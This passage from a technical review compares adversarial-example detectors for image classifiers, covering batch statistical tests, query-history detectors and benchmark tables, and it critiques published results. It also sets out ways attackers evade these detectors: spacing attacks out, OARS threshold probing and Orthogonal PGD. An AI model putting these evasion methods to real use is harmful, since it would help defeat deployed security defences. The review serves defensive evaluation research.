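where $s$ is the similarity of the features in the second-to-last layer, $q$ is a Gaussian similarity of the pictures themselves, and $\beta$ is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and two pictures of trucks have $q$ = 0.9. If their features are also alike, with $s$ = 0.9, the kernel is 0.82. If a perturbation changes one truck's features so that $s$ falls to 0.05, the kernel drops to 0.13, although the pixels have hardly changed. Gao and colleagues tune the kernel to maximise the estimated MMD² divided by its standard deviation, which approximately maximises test power.

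The third problem arises when an attacker makes many adversarial examples from one photograph. Shuffling then gives a wrong threshold, and the false alarm rate can rise above its target. SAMMD replaces shuffling with a "wild bootstrap", which multiplies the terms of the statistic by random numbers that are themselves correlated from one input to the next:

$$w_i = a\,w_{i-1} + \sqrt{1-a^2}\;z_i.$$

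Here $w_i$ is the random number for input $i$, $z_i$ is fresh random noise, and $a$, between 0 and 1, sets how long the correlation lasts. Clean inputs can depend on one another too. Fifty consecutive frames from one street camera are much more alike than fifty random street photographs, so a plain permutation test would probably flag them.

### USAD

In June 2026, Zhou and colleagues published USAD, a detection method designed to have more statistical power on small batches. They found that attacked and clean batches often had similar MMD values even when their features were spread out very differently. USAD measures this spread directly, along with the features' sensitivity to noise.

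The first statistic, variance discrepancy (VD), compares the spread of the features in the two sets. With a Gaussian kernel, every input has a similarity of 1 to itself, so the variance of a set is

$$V = 1 - (\text{average similarity of two different inputs}), \qquad \mathrm{VD} = (V_X - V_Y)^2.$$

If the average similarity is 0.7 in the reference set and 0.4 in the batch, the variances are 0.3 and 0.6, and VD, the squared difference between them, is 0.09. Because the difference is squared, VD increases whether the batch is more spread out or more tightly clustered than the reference set.

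The second, perturbation-based covariance discrepancy (PCD), works as follows:

1. Make $K$ copies of each input, usually 200, and add random noise with a standard deviation of 1/255 to each copy.
2. Compute the classifier's features for every copy, and from them a covariance matrix for the input, which describes how far and in which directions the noise moves its features.
3. Compute the MMD between the reference set's covariance matrices and the batch's.

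PCD should detect attacked images near a decision boundary, where a little noise changes the features a lot. In a synthetic test, moving the batch towards the boundary raised PCD from 0 to 1.64 and left VD near zero, while spreading the batch out raised only VD.

USAD then combines the two values in a vector $v = (\mathrm{VD}, \mathrm{PCD})^{\top}$ and computes

$$T = v^{\top}\,\hat\Sigma^{-1}\,v,$$

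where $\hat\Sigma$ describes how VD and PCD vary together on clean data. Suppose VD is 3 standard deviations in size and PCD is 2. If the two are uncorrelated, $T$ is 9 + 4 = 13. If their correlation is 0.8, $T$ is only 9.4, because the second value partly repeats the first. A permutation test on $T$ gives the threshold.

The table shows test power on CIFAR-10 under PGD at 4/255, with a false alarm rate of 5%. MMD-DUAL is an older test that combines several kernels. In the last column, 40 of the 50 inputs are clean.

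| Test | 10 attacked inputs | 20 attacked inputs | 50 attacked inputs | 10 attacked among 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAMMD | 0.292 | 0.486 | 0.832 | 0.052 |
| MMD-DUAL | 0.752 | 0.978 | 1.000 | 0.068 |
| PCD alone | 0.486 | 0.828 | 1.000 | 0.066 |
| VD alone | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.778 |
| USAD | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.350 |

Most of USAD's advantage in this table comes from VD. When 80% of the batch is clean, PCD detects almost nothing, and including it cuts power from 0.778 to 0.350. Adding more statistics can also reduce power. When Zhou and colleagues added MMD to USAD, its power at 1/255 fell from 0.769 to 0.611.

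PCD is more useful with other classifiers. On a wide CIFAR-10 network, VD's power against the same attack was only 0.321, compared with 0.937 for PCD and 0.959 for USAD. A defender who doesn't know which sign an attack will leave could run both VD and USAD, each with a 2.5% false alarm rate, which keeps the combined rate at or below 5%.

The attacks in these tests were weak. PGD took only five steps, each a fifth of the perturbation budget, and the batches contained only pictures that had fooled the classifier.

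Zhou and colleagues also tried an adaptive version of PGD that maximises

$$\sum_i L(g(x_i + \delta_i), c_i) \;-\; T\big(X, \{x_i + \delta_i\}\big),$$

so it tries to fool the classifier and keep the batch's statistic low at the same time. With 10 inputs, VD's power fell from 1.000 to 0.186 and USAD's from 1.000 to 0.818. With 20 inputs, USAD's was 0.998. The attacker can apparently hide the change in spread more easily than the sensitivity to noise. The formula gives the statistic a fixed weight, however, and an attacker who tuned that weight might do better. An adaptive Carlini-Wagner attack reduced USAD's power to 0.448 even with batches of 50.

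PCD takes most of the running time, because the classifier has to process every noisy copy. The next table shows PCD's power and total time for a batch of 10 and a reference set of 100:

| Noisy copies per input | Power at 4/255 | Time per batch |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.348 | 0.239 seconds |
| 100 | 0.500 | 0.374 seconds |
| 200 | 0.498 | 0.643 seconds |

Halving the usual 200 copies therefore does not measurably reduce power. In a separate timing with 50 inputs per set, USAD took 0.132 seconds per test on CIFAR-10 and 0.772 seconds on ImageNet, while VD alone took about 0.016 seconds on either. Zhou and colleagues estimate that computing comparisons among clean pictures in advance would make USAD at least twice as fast.

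### Limits of a batch alarm

Both the alarm and the guarantee on false alarms apply to the whole batch. VD and PCD are sums over the inputs, so a defender can rank the inputs by how much each one adds and inspect the highest first. Zhou and colleagues do not guarantee that this ranking finds the attacks, and they suggest running a single-input detector on flagged batches.

The test also reacts to any change in the features it measures, whether or not an attacker caused it. Zhou and colleagues tried it on CIFAR-10.1, a set of new pictures that other researchers collected to resemble CIFAR-10. With a target false-alarm rate of 5%, PCD flagged 7.8% of these clean batches and VD flagged 9.8%. With a higher threshold that flagged only 1% of the clean batches, the test still caught more than 99% of batches made up entirely of PGD attacks at 4/255. But setting that threshold requires a sample of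 the new pictures. A new camera could also cause a much larger shift. Larger batches make this problem worse, because they help the test detect harmless shifts as well as attacks.

Attacks that are rare within a batch are the hardest to detect. With 100 reference pictures and PGD at 8/255, USAD's power was:

| Share of the batch that is adversarial | Batch of 50 | Batch of 200 | Batch of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
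| 10% | 0.650 | 0.889 | 0.961 |
| 5% | 0.150 | 0.319 | 0.396 |
| 2% | 0.050 | 0.094 | 0.111 |

A batch of 50 inputs containing one attack is no more likely to raise an alarm than a clean batch. If one input in 1,000 is an attack and the attacks arrive at random, nearly every affected batch of 50 will contain only one. Batch tests are therefore much better suited to bursts of attacks than to isolated ones, and a patient attacker can exploit this by spacing attacks out.

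Zhou and colleagues give a rule for how the required sample grows. If $\eta$ is the adversarial share and $\Delta$ is the strength of the signal, power depends roughly on

$$\frac{nm}{n+m}\;\eta^2\,\Delta^2.$$

Halving the adversarial share therefore requires four times the effective sample size $nm/(n+m)$ to keep the same power. With 100 reference pictures, the effective size is 33 for a batch of 50 and stays below 100 however large the batch is. Reaching a power of 0.650 at a 5% share would require an effective size of about 133, or roughly 270 pictures in each set. At a 1% share, each set would need about 6,700.

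The frames of a video form a natural batch. With 40-frame clips, USAD's tests detected 81.5% of attacked videos from two classes of human activity, with no false alarms. But the reference frames came from the same class as the video, and a defender wouldn't know that class in advance.

### Testing the batch before purifying it

Rejecting a flagged batch also throws away its clean inputs. Zhang, Rubinstein and colleagues (2025), in *DDAD*, purify the batch instead:

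1. Collect 100 inputs and compute their MMD from a set of clean pictures, using a kernel like SAMMD's.
2. If the result is below a threshold, pass the inputs straight to the classifier.
3. Otherwise, pass all of them through a denoising network first, and classify the results.

Zhang and colleagues train the denoiser on adversarial images with added noise. Its training loss is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between clean and denoised images, plus a small penalty when the classifier mislabels the denoised images. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 with one type of classifier, under a PGD attack with 200 steps, 20 random draws per gradient and a perturbation limit of 8/255.

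| Defence | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 90.07% | 46.84% |
| Lee and Kim | 90.16% | 55.82% |
| Denoiser on every batch | 85.07% | 71.76% |
| Denoiser on flagged batches only | 94.16% | 67.53% |

The batch test raises clean accuracy by 9 points but lowers robust accuracy by 4. On ImageNet, at a perturbation size of 4/255, the full system had 78.61% clean and 53.85% robust accuracy, compared with 71.48% and 38.71% for DiffPure. It takes only about 3 milliseconds per CIFAR-10 image on an A100.

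The robustness figures may be too high. As printed, the paper's adaptive attack adds the MMD to the classifier's loss and increases the sum. Raising the MMD makes the batch more likely to be flagged, whereas an attacker who wants to skip the denoiser should lower it. The classifier's loss also has a weight of only 0.01. If the code matches the printed algorithm, the attack was much weaker than it could have been.

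Results for mixed batches raise a similar doubt. With 10% attacked pictures, overall accuracy was 91.22%. The clean pictures can account for about 85 percentage points of that, so the system must have labelled roughly 65% of the attacked pictures correctly. Zhang and colleagues explain that such a batch usually passes as clean and skips the denoiser. The unprotected classifier must then have labelled most of the attacked pictures correctly, which suggests that the attack wasn't aimed at it. An attacker who hid a few ordinary PGD pictures among clean ones would probably fool the classifier nearly every time.

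The threshold must also be chosen carefully. On ImageNet, raising it from 0.025 to 0.030 reduced robust accuracy from 53.75% to 0.46%, because the attacked batches then went straight to the classifier. On CIFAR-10, thresholds from 0.05 to 0.70 all gave the same result at 8/255.

Zhang and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason why an attacker can't easily evade such a test. They prove that

$$\text{error on attacked inputs} \;\leq\; \text{error on clean inputs} + d_1,$$

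where $d_1$ measures the difference between the clean and attacked distributions on a scale from 0 to 2. An attacker who makes the distributions more alike therefore lowers the limit on the damage. But an error rate can't exceed 1, so the limit means nothing once $d_1$ reaches 1, and even tiny perturbations can push it that high. A low MMD estimate from 100 pictures doesn't show that $d_1$ is small.

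Processing inputs in batches adds a delay, because the first user has to wait for the rest of the batch to arrive. Zhang and colleagues found that clean accuracy was stable only with batches of about 100. At 20 images a second, the first user would wait up to 5 seconds, which may be acceptable for a busy website but is too slow for a car.

### Comparing a user's successive queries

An attacker who can't compute gradients has to experiment on the live system. Attacks like Square Attack send the classifier hundreds or thousands of slightly different versions of one picture. Query-history detectors, also called stateful detectors, look for these near-duplicates, so they can catch an attack before the attacker finishes it.

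*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) introduced the idea of detecting attacks from a history of queries. Its detector uses a neural network to turn each query into a short list of numbers, stores the list, and measures the distance from each new query to its nearest neighbours in the history. Several very close neighbours suggest an attack. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) describes the common design as a classifier, a feature extractor, a store of past queries and a similarity threshold. If a new query is too similar to a stored one, the system can reject it or ban the account.

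*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) replaced the neural network with hashes, short codes from which nobody can practically recover the input. It computes a small set of hashes from different parts of each picture. Pictures that differ only slightly share most of their hashes, so the detector can find a match by looking up the hashes in a table. The lookup time doesn't grow with the number of stored queries. Blacklight also compares queries across all users, so switching accounts doesn't help an attacker.

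In Li and colleagues' tests, Blacklight detected most attacks within 2 to 6 queries, although the attacks needed thousands to succeed. The Boundary attack, which starts from a picture of a different class, took longer to detect, at just under 40 queries on average. Rejecting every detected query reduced the attacks' success rate to 0%. The success rate was 78% to 100% against Chen and colleagues' detector, because that detector clears its history after each alarm and flagged fewer than 2% of the attack queries.

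No query-history detector can stop an attacker who has the classifier's weights or who builds the adversarial example on a substitute network, because such an attacker needs only one query. Blacklight's operator also has to clear its stored query history every day or two to save space, so a very slow attack may produce few matches.

Attackers have also learned to avoid matches. Chen and colleagues themselves proposed query blinding, which applies a simple transformation to each query so that the queries look less alike. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) introduced a stronger method called OARS. The attacker first sends test queries and uses the rejections to learn how different two pictures must be to avoid a match, then adjusts the attack to keep its queries at least that far apart. Attacks with OARS did much better than standard attacks and query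 blinding against four detectors: Chen and colleagues' original, Blacklight, PIHA and IIoT-SDA.

A stricter threshold would make OARS harder to carry out but would also flag more honest users. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) attributes both the false alarms and the successful evasions to comparing a new query with only one past query at a time. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (June 2026) gives stills from a security camera as an example of harmless queries that similarity detectors may flag. It also notes that some attacks still get past Blacklight.

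The 2026 paper also describes boundary detection, which flags accounts that send many pictures for which the classifier's two highest probabilities are almost equal, since attacks often search along the boundary between two labels. The method ignores how similar the pictures are, so security camera stills shouldn't trigger it unless the classifier is unsure about them. But an attacker whose queries have reached the boundary is probably already close to a working adversarial example, so detection may come too late.

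## How newer detectors compare with earlier ones under standard attacks

The scores in this section come from standard attacks, which are not designed to evade the detector, so they probably overstate how well these detectors would work against an attacker who knows about them. The scores can still help rule out weak detectors, because a detector that misses ordinary PGD is unlikely to catch an attack designed to evade it.

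Most of the evidence comes from comparisons in a 2021 review and in the papers that introduced Perturbation Forgery and RLT. LID is the only detector in all three, and its results range from excellent to barely better than guessing.

### Eight detectors in the 2021 review

Aldahdooh and colleagues tested eight detectors with the same code and counted only the attacks that fooled the classifier. On CIFAR-10, they attacked a convolutional network in three ways. Some attacks had full access to the classifier, with $L_\infty$ budgets from 8/255 to 32/255 and a range of $L_1$ and $L_2$ budgets. Others used the gradients of a near-copy with one extra dropout layer. The rest needed no gradients. The table gives average detection rates, with false alarm rates from the full-access test.

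| Detector | False alarms | Full access | Near-copy | No gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density with dropout uncertainty | 3.9% | 46.3% | 26.0% | 33.5% |
| LID | 10.0% | 67.1% | 30.4% | 88.8% |
| NSS | 6.6% | 47.9% | 46.8% | 22.8% |
| Feature squeezing | 5.1% | 43.9% | 44.5% | 47.9% |
| MagNet, detector only | 0.8% | 10.1% | 13.8% | 24.5% |
| DNR | 10.0% | 27.2% | 29.3% | 45.5% |
| SFAD | 10.9% | 51.7% | 65.5% | 93.0% |
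| NIC | 10.1% | 78.7% | not tested | 58.2% |

NSS looks for statistics that are unusual in natural pictures. DNR and SFAD train extra classifiers on the network's internal features. NIC, which is Ma and Liu's detector from Tramèr's audit, learns what normal activity looks like in each layer and how it changes from one layer to the next. NIC did best when the attacker had full access and SFAD did best in the other two tests, so a single average across the tests would hide these differences.

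Feature squeezing had an average detection rate of 84.5% in Xu and colleagues' own tests, with almost the same false alarm rate as in the review. Much of the drop in detection in the review comes from the choice of attacks. There, feature squeezing caught 75.6% of the weakest $L_1$ attacks but only 8.2% of PGD attacks at 8/255, barely more than its false alarm rate.

LID's average is especially hard to interpret because its false alarm rate isn't fixed. Its logistic regression gets a new cut-off each time it is trained on a new attack, and on CIFAR-10 the false alarm rate ranged from 0% to 24.7%. Against one $L_1$ attack, LID flagged 48.2% of attacked pictures and 24.7% of clean ones. Its average could be quite different at a fixed false alarm rate.

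Results on handwritten digits are a poor guide to results on photographs. Feature squeezing caught 94.6% of full-access attacks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, but only 28.6% on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs. NIC caught 100% of each of the 21 attacks on Tiny-ImageNet. This is suspicious because it missed a fifth of the attacks on CIFAR-10. NIC may have reacted to some difference in how the attacked pictures were prepared.

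### Perturbation Forgery on 100 ImageNet classes

Wang and colleagues tested Perturbation Forgery on 100 ImageNet classes with a perturbation budget of 4/255. They generated 1,000 adversarial images with each attack and compared five detectors, none of which had trained on the attacks in the table. MIM is a version of BIM that adds momentum to its steps.

| Detector | PGD | MIM | AutoAttack | Seconds per 100 pictures |
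|---|---|---|---|---|
| LID | 0.9750 | 0.9146 | 0.9124 | 1.80 |
| LiBRe | 0.9548 | 0.8725 | 0.8653 | 2.56 |
| SPAD | 0.9851 | 0.9820 | 0.9890 | 4.56 |
| EPS-AD | 0.9989 | 0.9918 | 0.9998 | 396.81 |
| Perturbation Forgery | 0.9912 | 0.9931 | 0.9941 | 4.85 |

The first three numeric columns are AUROCs. LiBRe turns the classifier into a Bayesian neural network, which estimates the uncertainty of its predictions. SPAD, an earlier method by some of the same researchers, learns from altered pictures of real faces. Wang and colleagues list AutoAttack as an adaptive attack, but the attacker in this test didn't know about the detector.

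With 1,000 attacked and 1,000 clean pictures, an AUROC near 0.99 is uncertain by about 0.004 either way. The difference between EPS-AD and Perturbation Forgery on MIM could therefore be chance, but EPS-AD's lead on PGD probably isn't. Even that small lead can matter at a usable threshold. By the limit on the miss rate given earlier, a detector with an AUROC of 0.9989 misses at most 2.2% of attacks at a 5% false alarm rate, while one with an AUROC of 0.9912 could miss up to 17.6%.

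EPS-AD is accurate but very slow. At these speeds, checking a million pictures a day would take LID 5 hours of processor time and Perturbation Forgery 13.5 hours, while EPS-AD would need 46 processors running around the clock.

The ranking changes when a generative model makes the perturbation. The first three attacks in the next table use generative adversarial networks and the last two use diffusion models. DIRE detects AI-generated pictures by measuring how well a diffusion model can reconstruct the input.

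| Detector | CDA | TTP | M3D | Diff-Attack | Diff-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPAD | 0.9385 | 0.9064 | 0.8984 | 0.8862 | 0.8879 |
| EPS-AD | 0.9674 | 0.6997 | 0.7265 | 0.4700 | 0.1507 |
| DIRE | 0.8976 | 0.9097 | 0.9129 | 0.9097 | 0.9143 |
| Perturbation Forgery | 0.9878 | 0.9678 | 0.9364 | 0.9223 | 0.9223 |

EPS-AD scores only 0.1507 against Diff-PGD. Reversing its score would give 0.8493, so the score still carries information about the attack, but a defender can't know in advance which attacks require the reversal. EPS-AD is therefore the best choice against PGD and the worst against Diff-PGD.

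Perturbation Forgery has the highest score in every column, but its lead over DIRE on Diff-PGD is only 0.008, which could be chance if this test also used about 1,000 images per attack. An AUROC of 0.92 is too low to guarantee any detections at a 5% false alarm rate, so the detection rate at that setting has to be measured. Wang and colleagues left LID and LiBRe out of this test, so it doesn't show how well the two fastest detectors catch generative attacks.

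LID and Perturbation Forgery were also tested on faces, against printed stickers, glasses and masks that fool face recognition. LID's AUROC was between 0.51 and 0.65, while Perturbation Forgery's was 0.9999 for all three. LiBRe scored 0.9993 on masks but 0.5345 on TIPIM, which changes a face picture digitally. A detector's result on one kind of attack is evidently a poor guide to its result on another, even when both use pictures of faces.

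### RLT on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Yun and colleagues compared RLT with a different set of detectors, using a ResNet-110 classifier on CIFAR-10. They trained the detectors that learn from attacked images both with and without the test attack. The next table gives AUROCs for three attacks, with a perturbation budget of 0.05 (about 12.8/255) for FGSM and 8/255 for the other two.

| Detector | Test attack in training | FGSM | AutoAttack | Square Attack |
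|---|---|---|---|---|
| DkNN | Same result either way | 0.6155 | 0.5212 | 0.5946 |
| LID | Yes | 0.7361 | 0.5633 | 0.8594 |
| Latent neighbourhood graph | Yes | 0.9988 | 0.8403 | 0.9882 |
| Latent neighbourhood graph | No | 0.9851 | 0.5847 | 0.9471 |
| BEYOND | Uses no attacks | 0.9889 | 0.9916 | 0.9927 |
| RLT | Uses no attacks | 0.9985 | 0.9999 | 0.9595 |

Detectors that learn from attacks risk doing worse on attacks they haven't seen. The latent neighbourhood graph's AUROC on AutoAttack was 0.84 when it had trained on AutoAttack and 0.58 when it hadn't. BEYOND and RLT avoid this gap because they train only on clean images. However, RLT's starting layers are chosen using attacks, which raised its AUROC on PGD by up to 3.55 percentage points.

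RLT's AutoAttack score is the one that doesn't fit its reported detection rates, which were 88.86% at a 5% false alarm rate, 89.90% at 10%, 91.88% at 25% and 93.87% at 50% with the same classifier and budget. The curve behind the AUROC can only rise, so the largest area these four points allow is

$$0.05(0.8886) + 0.05(0.8990) + 0.15(0.9188) + 0.25(0.9387) + 0.50(1) \approx 0.962.$$

If the detection rates are right, BEYOND is better than RLT on AutoAttack as well as on Square Attack.

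For ImageNet, Yun and colleagues used a DenseNet-121 classifier. They used the same budget for FGSM and a budget of 0.02, or about 5.1/255, for PGD.

| Detector | Test attack in training | FGSM | PGD | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DkNN | Same result either way | 0.8916 | 0.7800 | 0.6891 |
| LID | Yes | 0.9924 | 0.9809 | 0.5883 |
| LID | No | 0.9032 | 0.5256 | not tested |
| Latent neighbourhood graph | Yes | 0.9953 | 0.9842 | 0.8605 |
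| Latent neighbourhood graph | No | 0.9685 | 0.8961 | not tested |
| BEYOND | Uses no attacks | 0.9759 | 0.9626 | 0.9546 |
| RLT | Uses no attacks | 0.9760 | 0.9999 | 0.9119 |

RLT detects PGD attacks clearly better than BEYOND, matches it on FGSM, and does worse on Carlini-Wagner. Both older detectors outperform RLT and BEYOND on FGSM after training on it, but the newer detectors' performance drops much less than LID's when the attack is unfamiliar.

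RLT's advantage over LID also depends on the classifier. With a vision transformer, which processes a picture as a sequence of patches, and a budget of about 7.7/255, RLT scored 0.9068 against PGD attacks on CIFAR-10, while LID scored 0.8289. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, LID did better against FGSM, scoring 0.9105 to RLT's 0.8818.

Combining RT and LT, the two scores that make up RLT, mainly protects against choosing the worse one for a given network. Yun and colleagues tested four small convolutional networks on CIFAR-100 and averaged the AUROC over FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack. RT alone scored highest on two networks, LT alone on one, and the combination on one. LT alone averaged only 0.9133 on MobileNet, while the combination averaged at least 0.9731 on every network.

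### What the cost figures leave out

Yun and colleagues also compared costs with the ResNet-110 classifier:

| Detector | Operations per input, billions | Added parameters, millions | Relative to the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent neighbourhood graph | 0.286 | 8.33 | 4.81 times |
| BEYOND | 0.715 | 20.62 | 11.91 times |
| RLT | 0.491 | 2.59 | 1.49 times |

RLT adds one-eighth as many parameters as BEYOND. BEYOND's published operation count covers only one of the 51 images it processes, so the correct total is about 36 billion operations.

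RLT's figure of 0.491 billion also seems too low. ResNet-110 has 108 main convolutional layers, each with about 2.4 million multiplications, so one run takes about 0.25 billion. RLT usually runs the classifier on four altered copies of the input, which already takes about 1 billion. A single-copy version could fit within the published figure, and Yun and colleagues found that one copy worked about as well as four. Even if RLT uses four copies, the corrected figures show BEYOND needing roughly 35 times as much computation, while the published figures suggest only 1.5 times as much.

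With some classifiers, RLT can be much smaller and still detect attacks almost as well. On CIFAR-100 with ResNet-110, a version with 4% as many parameters as the classifier had an AUROC of 0.9963 on PGD, compared with 0.9984 for the largest version. With MobileNet, the smallest version scored 0.8766 and the largest 0.9737, so a defender has to compare sizes again for each classifier.

The two papers' figures for computing requirements can't be combined because they use different measures. Wang and colleagues report seconds, without naming the processor in the main paper, while Yun and colleagues report operations and parameters. For the older detectors, Aldahdooh and colleagues only rate training effort, storage and delay on a three-level scale. They rate NIC high on all three and say it increases the running time of a ResNet-50 classifier by up to 28%.

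### Why LID scores 0.98 in one test and 0.53 in another

On ImageNet images attacked with PGD, LID had an AUROC of 0.9750 in Wang and colleagues' test. In Yun and colleagues' test, it had an AUROC of 0.9809 when it was trained on PGD and 0.5256 when it wasn't. Wang and colleagues say that PGD was unseen in their test, so training on the attack doesn't explain why their result is about 0.45 higher than the lower of Yun and colleagues' two.

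| Setting | Wang and colleagues | Yun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures | 100 ImageNet classes | ImageNet, 1,000 classes |
| Classifier | Not named in the main paper | DenseNet-121 |
| Budget | 4/255 | About 5.1/255 |
| PGD steps | 10 steps of 2/255 | 50 steps of about 0.5/255 |
| LID's training when PGD was unseen | Not stated | Probably Carlini-Wagner |

The perturbation budget can't easily explain the difference, because Yun and colleagues allowed slightly larger changes, which are usually easier for LID to detect. In the 2021 review, LID's detection rate for PGD on CIFAR-10 rose from 94.4% at a budget of 8/255 to 99.2% at 16/255.

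The number of classes may matter more. LID measures distances to a random batch of 100 clean pictures. If the classes are equally common, the chance that a batch includes a given class is 63% with 100 classes but less than 10% with 1,000. This could make LID's estimates less informative on the full dataset. It can't be the full explanation, though, because LID reached 0.9809 on that dataset after training on PGD.

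The attack LID trained on probably matters more. Yun and colleagues report results on unseen attacks for every attack except Carlini-Wagner, which suggests that the detectors had trained on that one. LID detected Carlini-Wagner poorly even after training on it, so perhaps there was little for it to learn. Wang and colleagues don't say which attack LID trained on. If it was FGSM, which their own method starts from, then PGD was closely related to the training attack. An "unseen" attack can therefore be anything from a slight variation on the training attack to a completely different kind.

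Reported results for LID differ between studies even under PGD, a standard attack. In the review, LID trained on PGD at 8/255 detected 94.39% of those attacks on CIFAR-10, with a false alarm rate of 1.81%. AUROC is at least $(1-\alpha)d$, where $\alpha$ is the false alarm rate and $d$ the detection rate, so LID's AUROC was at least 0.927. Yun and colleagues report 0.680 on the same dataset, also with PGD in training, but they used a smaller perturbation budget and a different classifier.

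The network used to make the attacks also matters. LID's detection rate on PGD images fell from 94.39% to 2.78% when Aldahdooh and colleagues made the images on a near-copy of the classifier instead of the classifier itself. The false alarm rate did not change, so they apparently used the same trained detector in both tests.

A fair comparison of detectors would fix the following:

- the pictures and the classifier, with the attacked pictures saved so that every detector gets the same ones
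- the budget, step size and number of steps, and the network used to compute the attack
- the attacks that each detector trains on, with at least one test attack of a clearly different kind
- whether attacks that fail to fool the classifier count
- the false alarm rate, set on clean pictures that no detector trained on
- the effort spent on tuning each detector, including the older ones

The 2021 review held most of these constant, but not the false alarm rate. Wan and Yang's test of eight detectors for CLIP held that rate at 0.1%.

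### The limits set by the choice of baselines

Papers on new detectors still often use methods from 2018 as baselines. In October 2026, Vashagh and Razavi-Far compared their detector for CLIP with baselines that apply geometric measures to the model's features (LID and Mahalanobis distance are typical examples of such measures). They report that their detector beat these baselines in tests on three datasets, three versions of CLIP and five kinds of attack, and that it still worked fairly well on attacks absent from its training. But the original LID detector, designed by Ma and colleagues, combines estimates from every layer of a classifier, so beating LID computed on a frozen CLIP model's features is weak evidence that a new detector would beat the original.

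Mahalanobis distance is also still used as a component of new methods, such as the detector that Zhang and colleagues published in July 2026. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Yun and colleagues included it in the comparisons above, so it is unclear how it compares with the newer detectors.

A more serious gap is that both newer comparisons leave out NIC and SFAD. In the 2021 review, NIC caught the most full-access attacks on CIFAR-10, and SFAD did best in the other two CIFAR-10 tests. The large gains over LID and DkNN therefore don't show how much detectors have improved since 2021, because LID and DkNN weren't the strongest detectors even then.

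The newer detectors haven't been compared with each other either. Wang and colleagues left out BEYOND and the latent neighbourhood graph, and Yun and colleagues left out EPS-AD and Perturbation Forgery. The baseline they share, LID, can't be used to link the two comparisons because its score can move by 45 points.

In the tables, newer detectors are not consistently more accurate on familiar attacks. LID and the latent neighbourhood graph both scored above 0.98 on ImageNet against FGSM and PGD, the attacks they were trained on. The evidence for progress is much stronger on unfamiliar attacks, where BEYOND, RLT and Perturbation Forgery mostly stayed above 0.9 and the older detectors sometimes scored close to chance. Speed has also improved, at least compared with EPS-AD and BEYOND, though LID was still the fastest detector that Wang and colleagues timed.

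A defender choosing among the newer detectors must first consider their access to the classifier, because RLT needs its activations while Perturbation Forgery needs only the input image. If both are possible, the only reliable way to choose is to test them on the same saved attacks against the defender's own classifier, preferably with NIC as the older baseline.

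## Testing a detector against an attacker who knows it

An attacker who knows about a detector needs a single perturbation that makes the classifier return a wrong label and keeps the detector's score at or below its threshold. An evaluator has to search for such perturbations as hard as a real attacker would. Most published detectors that faced a serious search have failed.

### One objective for two aims

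Let $g$ be the classifier, $c$ the correct label and $s$ the detector's score. The usual test combines both aims in one objective:

$$\max_z \; L(g(z), c) - \lambda\, s(z) \quad \text{such that} \quad \|z - x\|_p \leq \epsilon.$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets how much of the search goes into lowering the score. PGD can solve this problem if gradients pass through the whole detector. If they don't, for example because the detector ranks scores, the attacker replaces the step that blocks them with a smooth approximation, as BPDA does for purifiers.

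Choosing $\lambda$ is difficult. Suppose the detector flags pictures that score above 6. If $\lambda$ is too high, the search may return a picture of a truck that scores 1 but that the classifier still labels "truck". If $\lambda$ is too low, the classifier may label the truck "ship" with very high confidence, but the picture may score 40. In both cases the attacker has used part of the perturbation budget on an aim that was already met. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues call this perturbation waste in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (2021). The best $\lambda$ can differ between pictures and even change during a single search.

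The two aims can also conflict directly. Yun and colleagues measured this for RT, the part of their RLT detector that checks whether the earlier layers fit the last one. They computed the cosine of the angle between the direction that best fools the classifier and the direction that best lowers the RT score. The cosine is 1 for identical directions and -1 for opposite ones. On clean pictures the median was -0.03, so the aims hardly affected each other. On pictures that PGD had already pushed to a wrong label, the median was -0.76, and the directions conflicted for 99.8% of them. LT, the part that measures how unstable the output is, showed no such conflict, with a median of 0.09.

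Bryniarski and colleagues propose two attacks that don't need $\lambda$. One of them, Selective PGD, takes steps that raise the classifier's loss while the label is still correct, and steps that lower the detector's score once the label is wrong. If these two goals conflict, each step can undo the one before.

Orthogonal PGD also alternates, but it removes from each step the part that would affect the other aim. Let $u$ be the gradient of the classifier's loss and $v$ the gradient of the detector's score. While the label is correct, the attack moves along

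$$u - \frac{u \cdot v}{\|v\|^2}\, v.$$

Suppose a picture has only two pixels, with $u = (2, 1)$ and $v = (1, 0)$. Brightening either pixel helps fool the classifier, but brightening the first also raises the detector's score. The formula gives $(0, 1)$, so the attack changes only the second pixel. At the median angle that Yun and colleagues measured for RT on attacked pictures, about 65% of the step's length would remain.

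The attack formula printed in the paper is worth checking before implementation because, in the usual notation, it projects the wrong gradient, which would only rescale the original step. *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) prints the formula the same way. That paper applies adversarial training to the detector instead of the classifier. An attack changes the picture to raise the detector's loss, and the developer then adjusts the detector's weights to lower it.

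### How earlier detectors fared

Carlini and Wagner took their ten detectors from seven papers. They first used their own attack on the classifier alone, and six of the ten detectors already did much worse than their developers had believed. They then wrote a loss function for each detector and attacked the classifier and detector together. The table covers six of the detectors and gives sizes as average $L_2$ changes. Without a detector, the attack needed an average change of 2.05 on MNIST and 0.169 on CIFAR-10.

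| Detector | Dataset | Attacker unaware of the detector | Change needed by an aware attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier with an extra "adversarial" class | MNIST | 98.5% flagged | 2.26 |
| Separate detection network | MNIST | 98% flagged | 2.31 |
| Detection network on inner layers | CIFAR-10 | 81% flagged, with 28% false alarms | 0.227 |
| Kernel density | MNIST | most flagged | 3.81 |
| Dropout uncertainty | MNIST | 75% flagged | 3.68 |
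| Blur over 3 by 3 pixels | MNIST | 80% of the mildest attacks undone | no increase |

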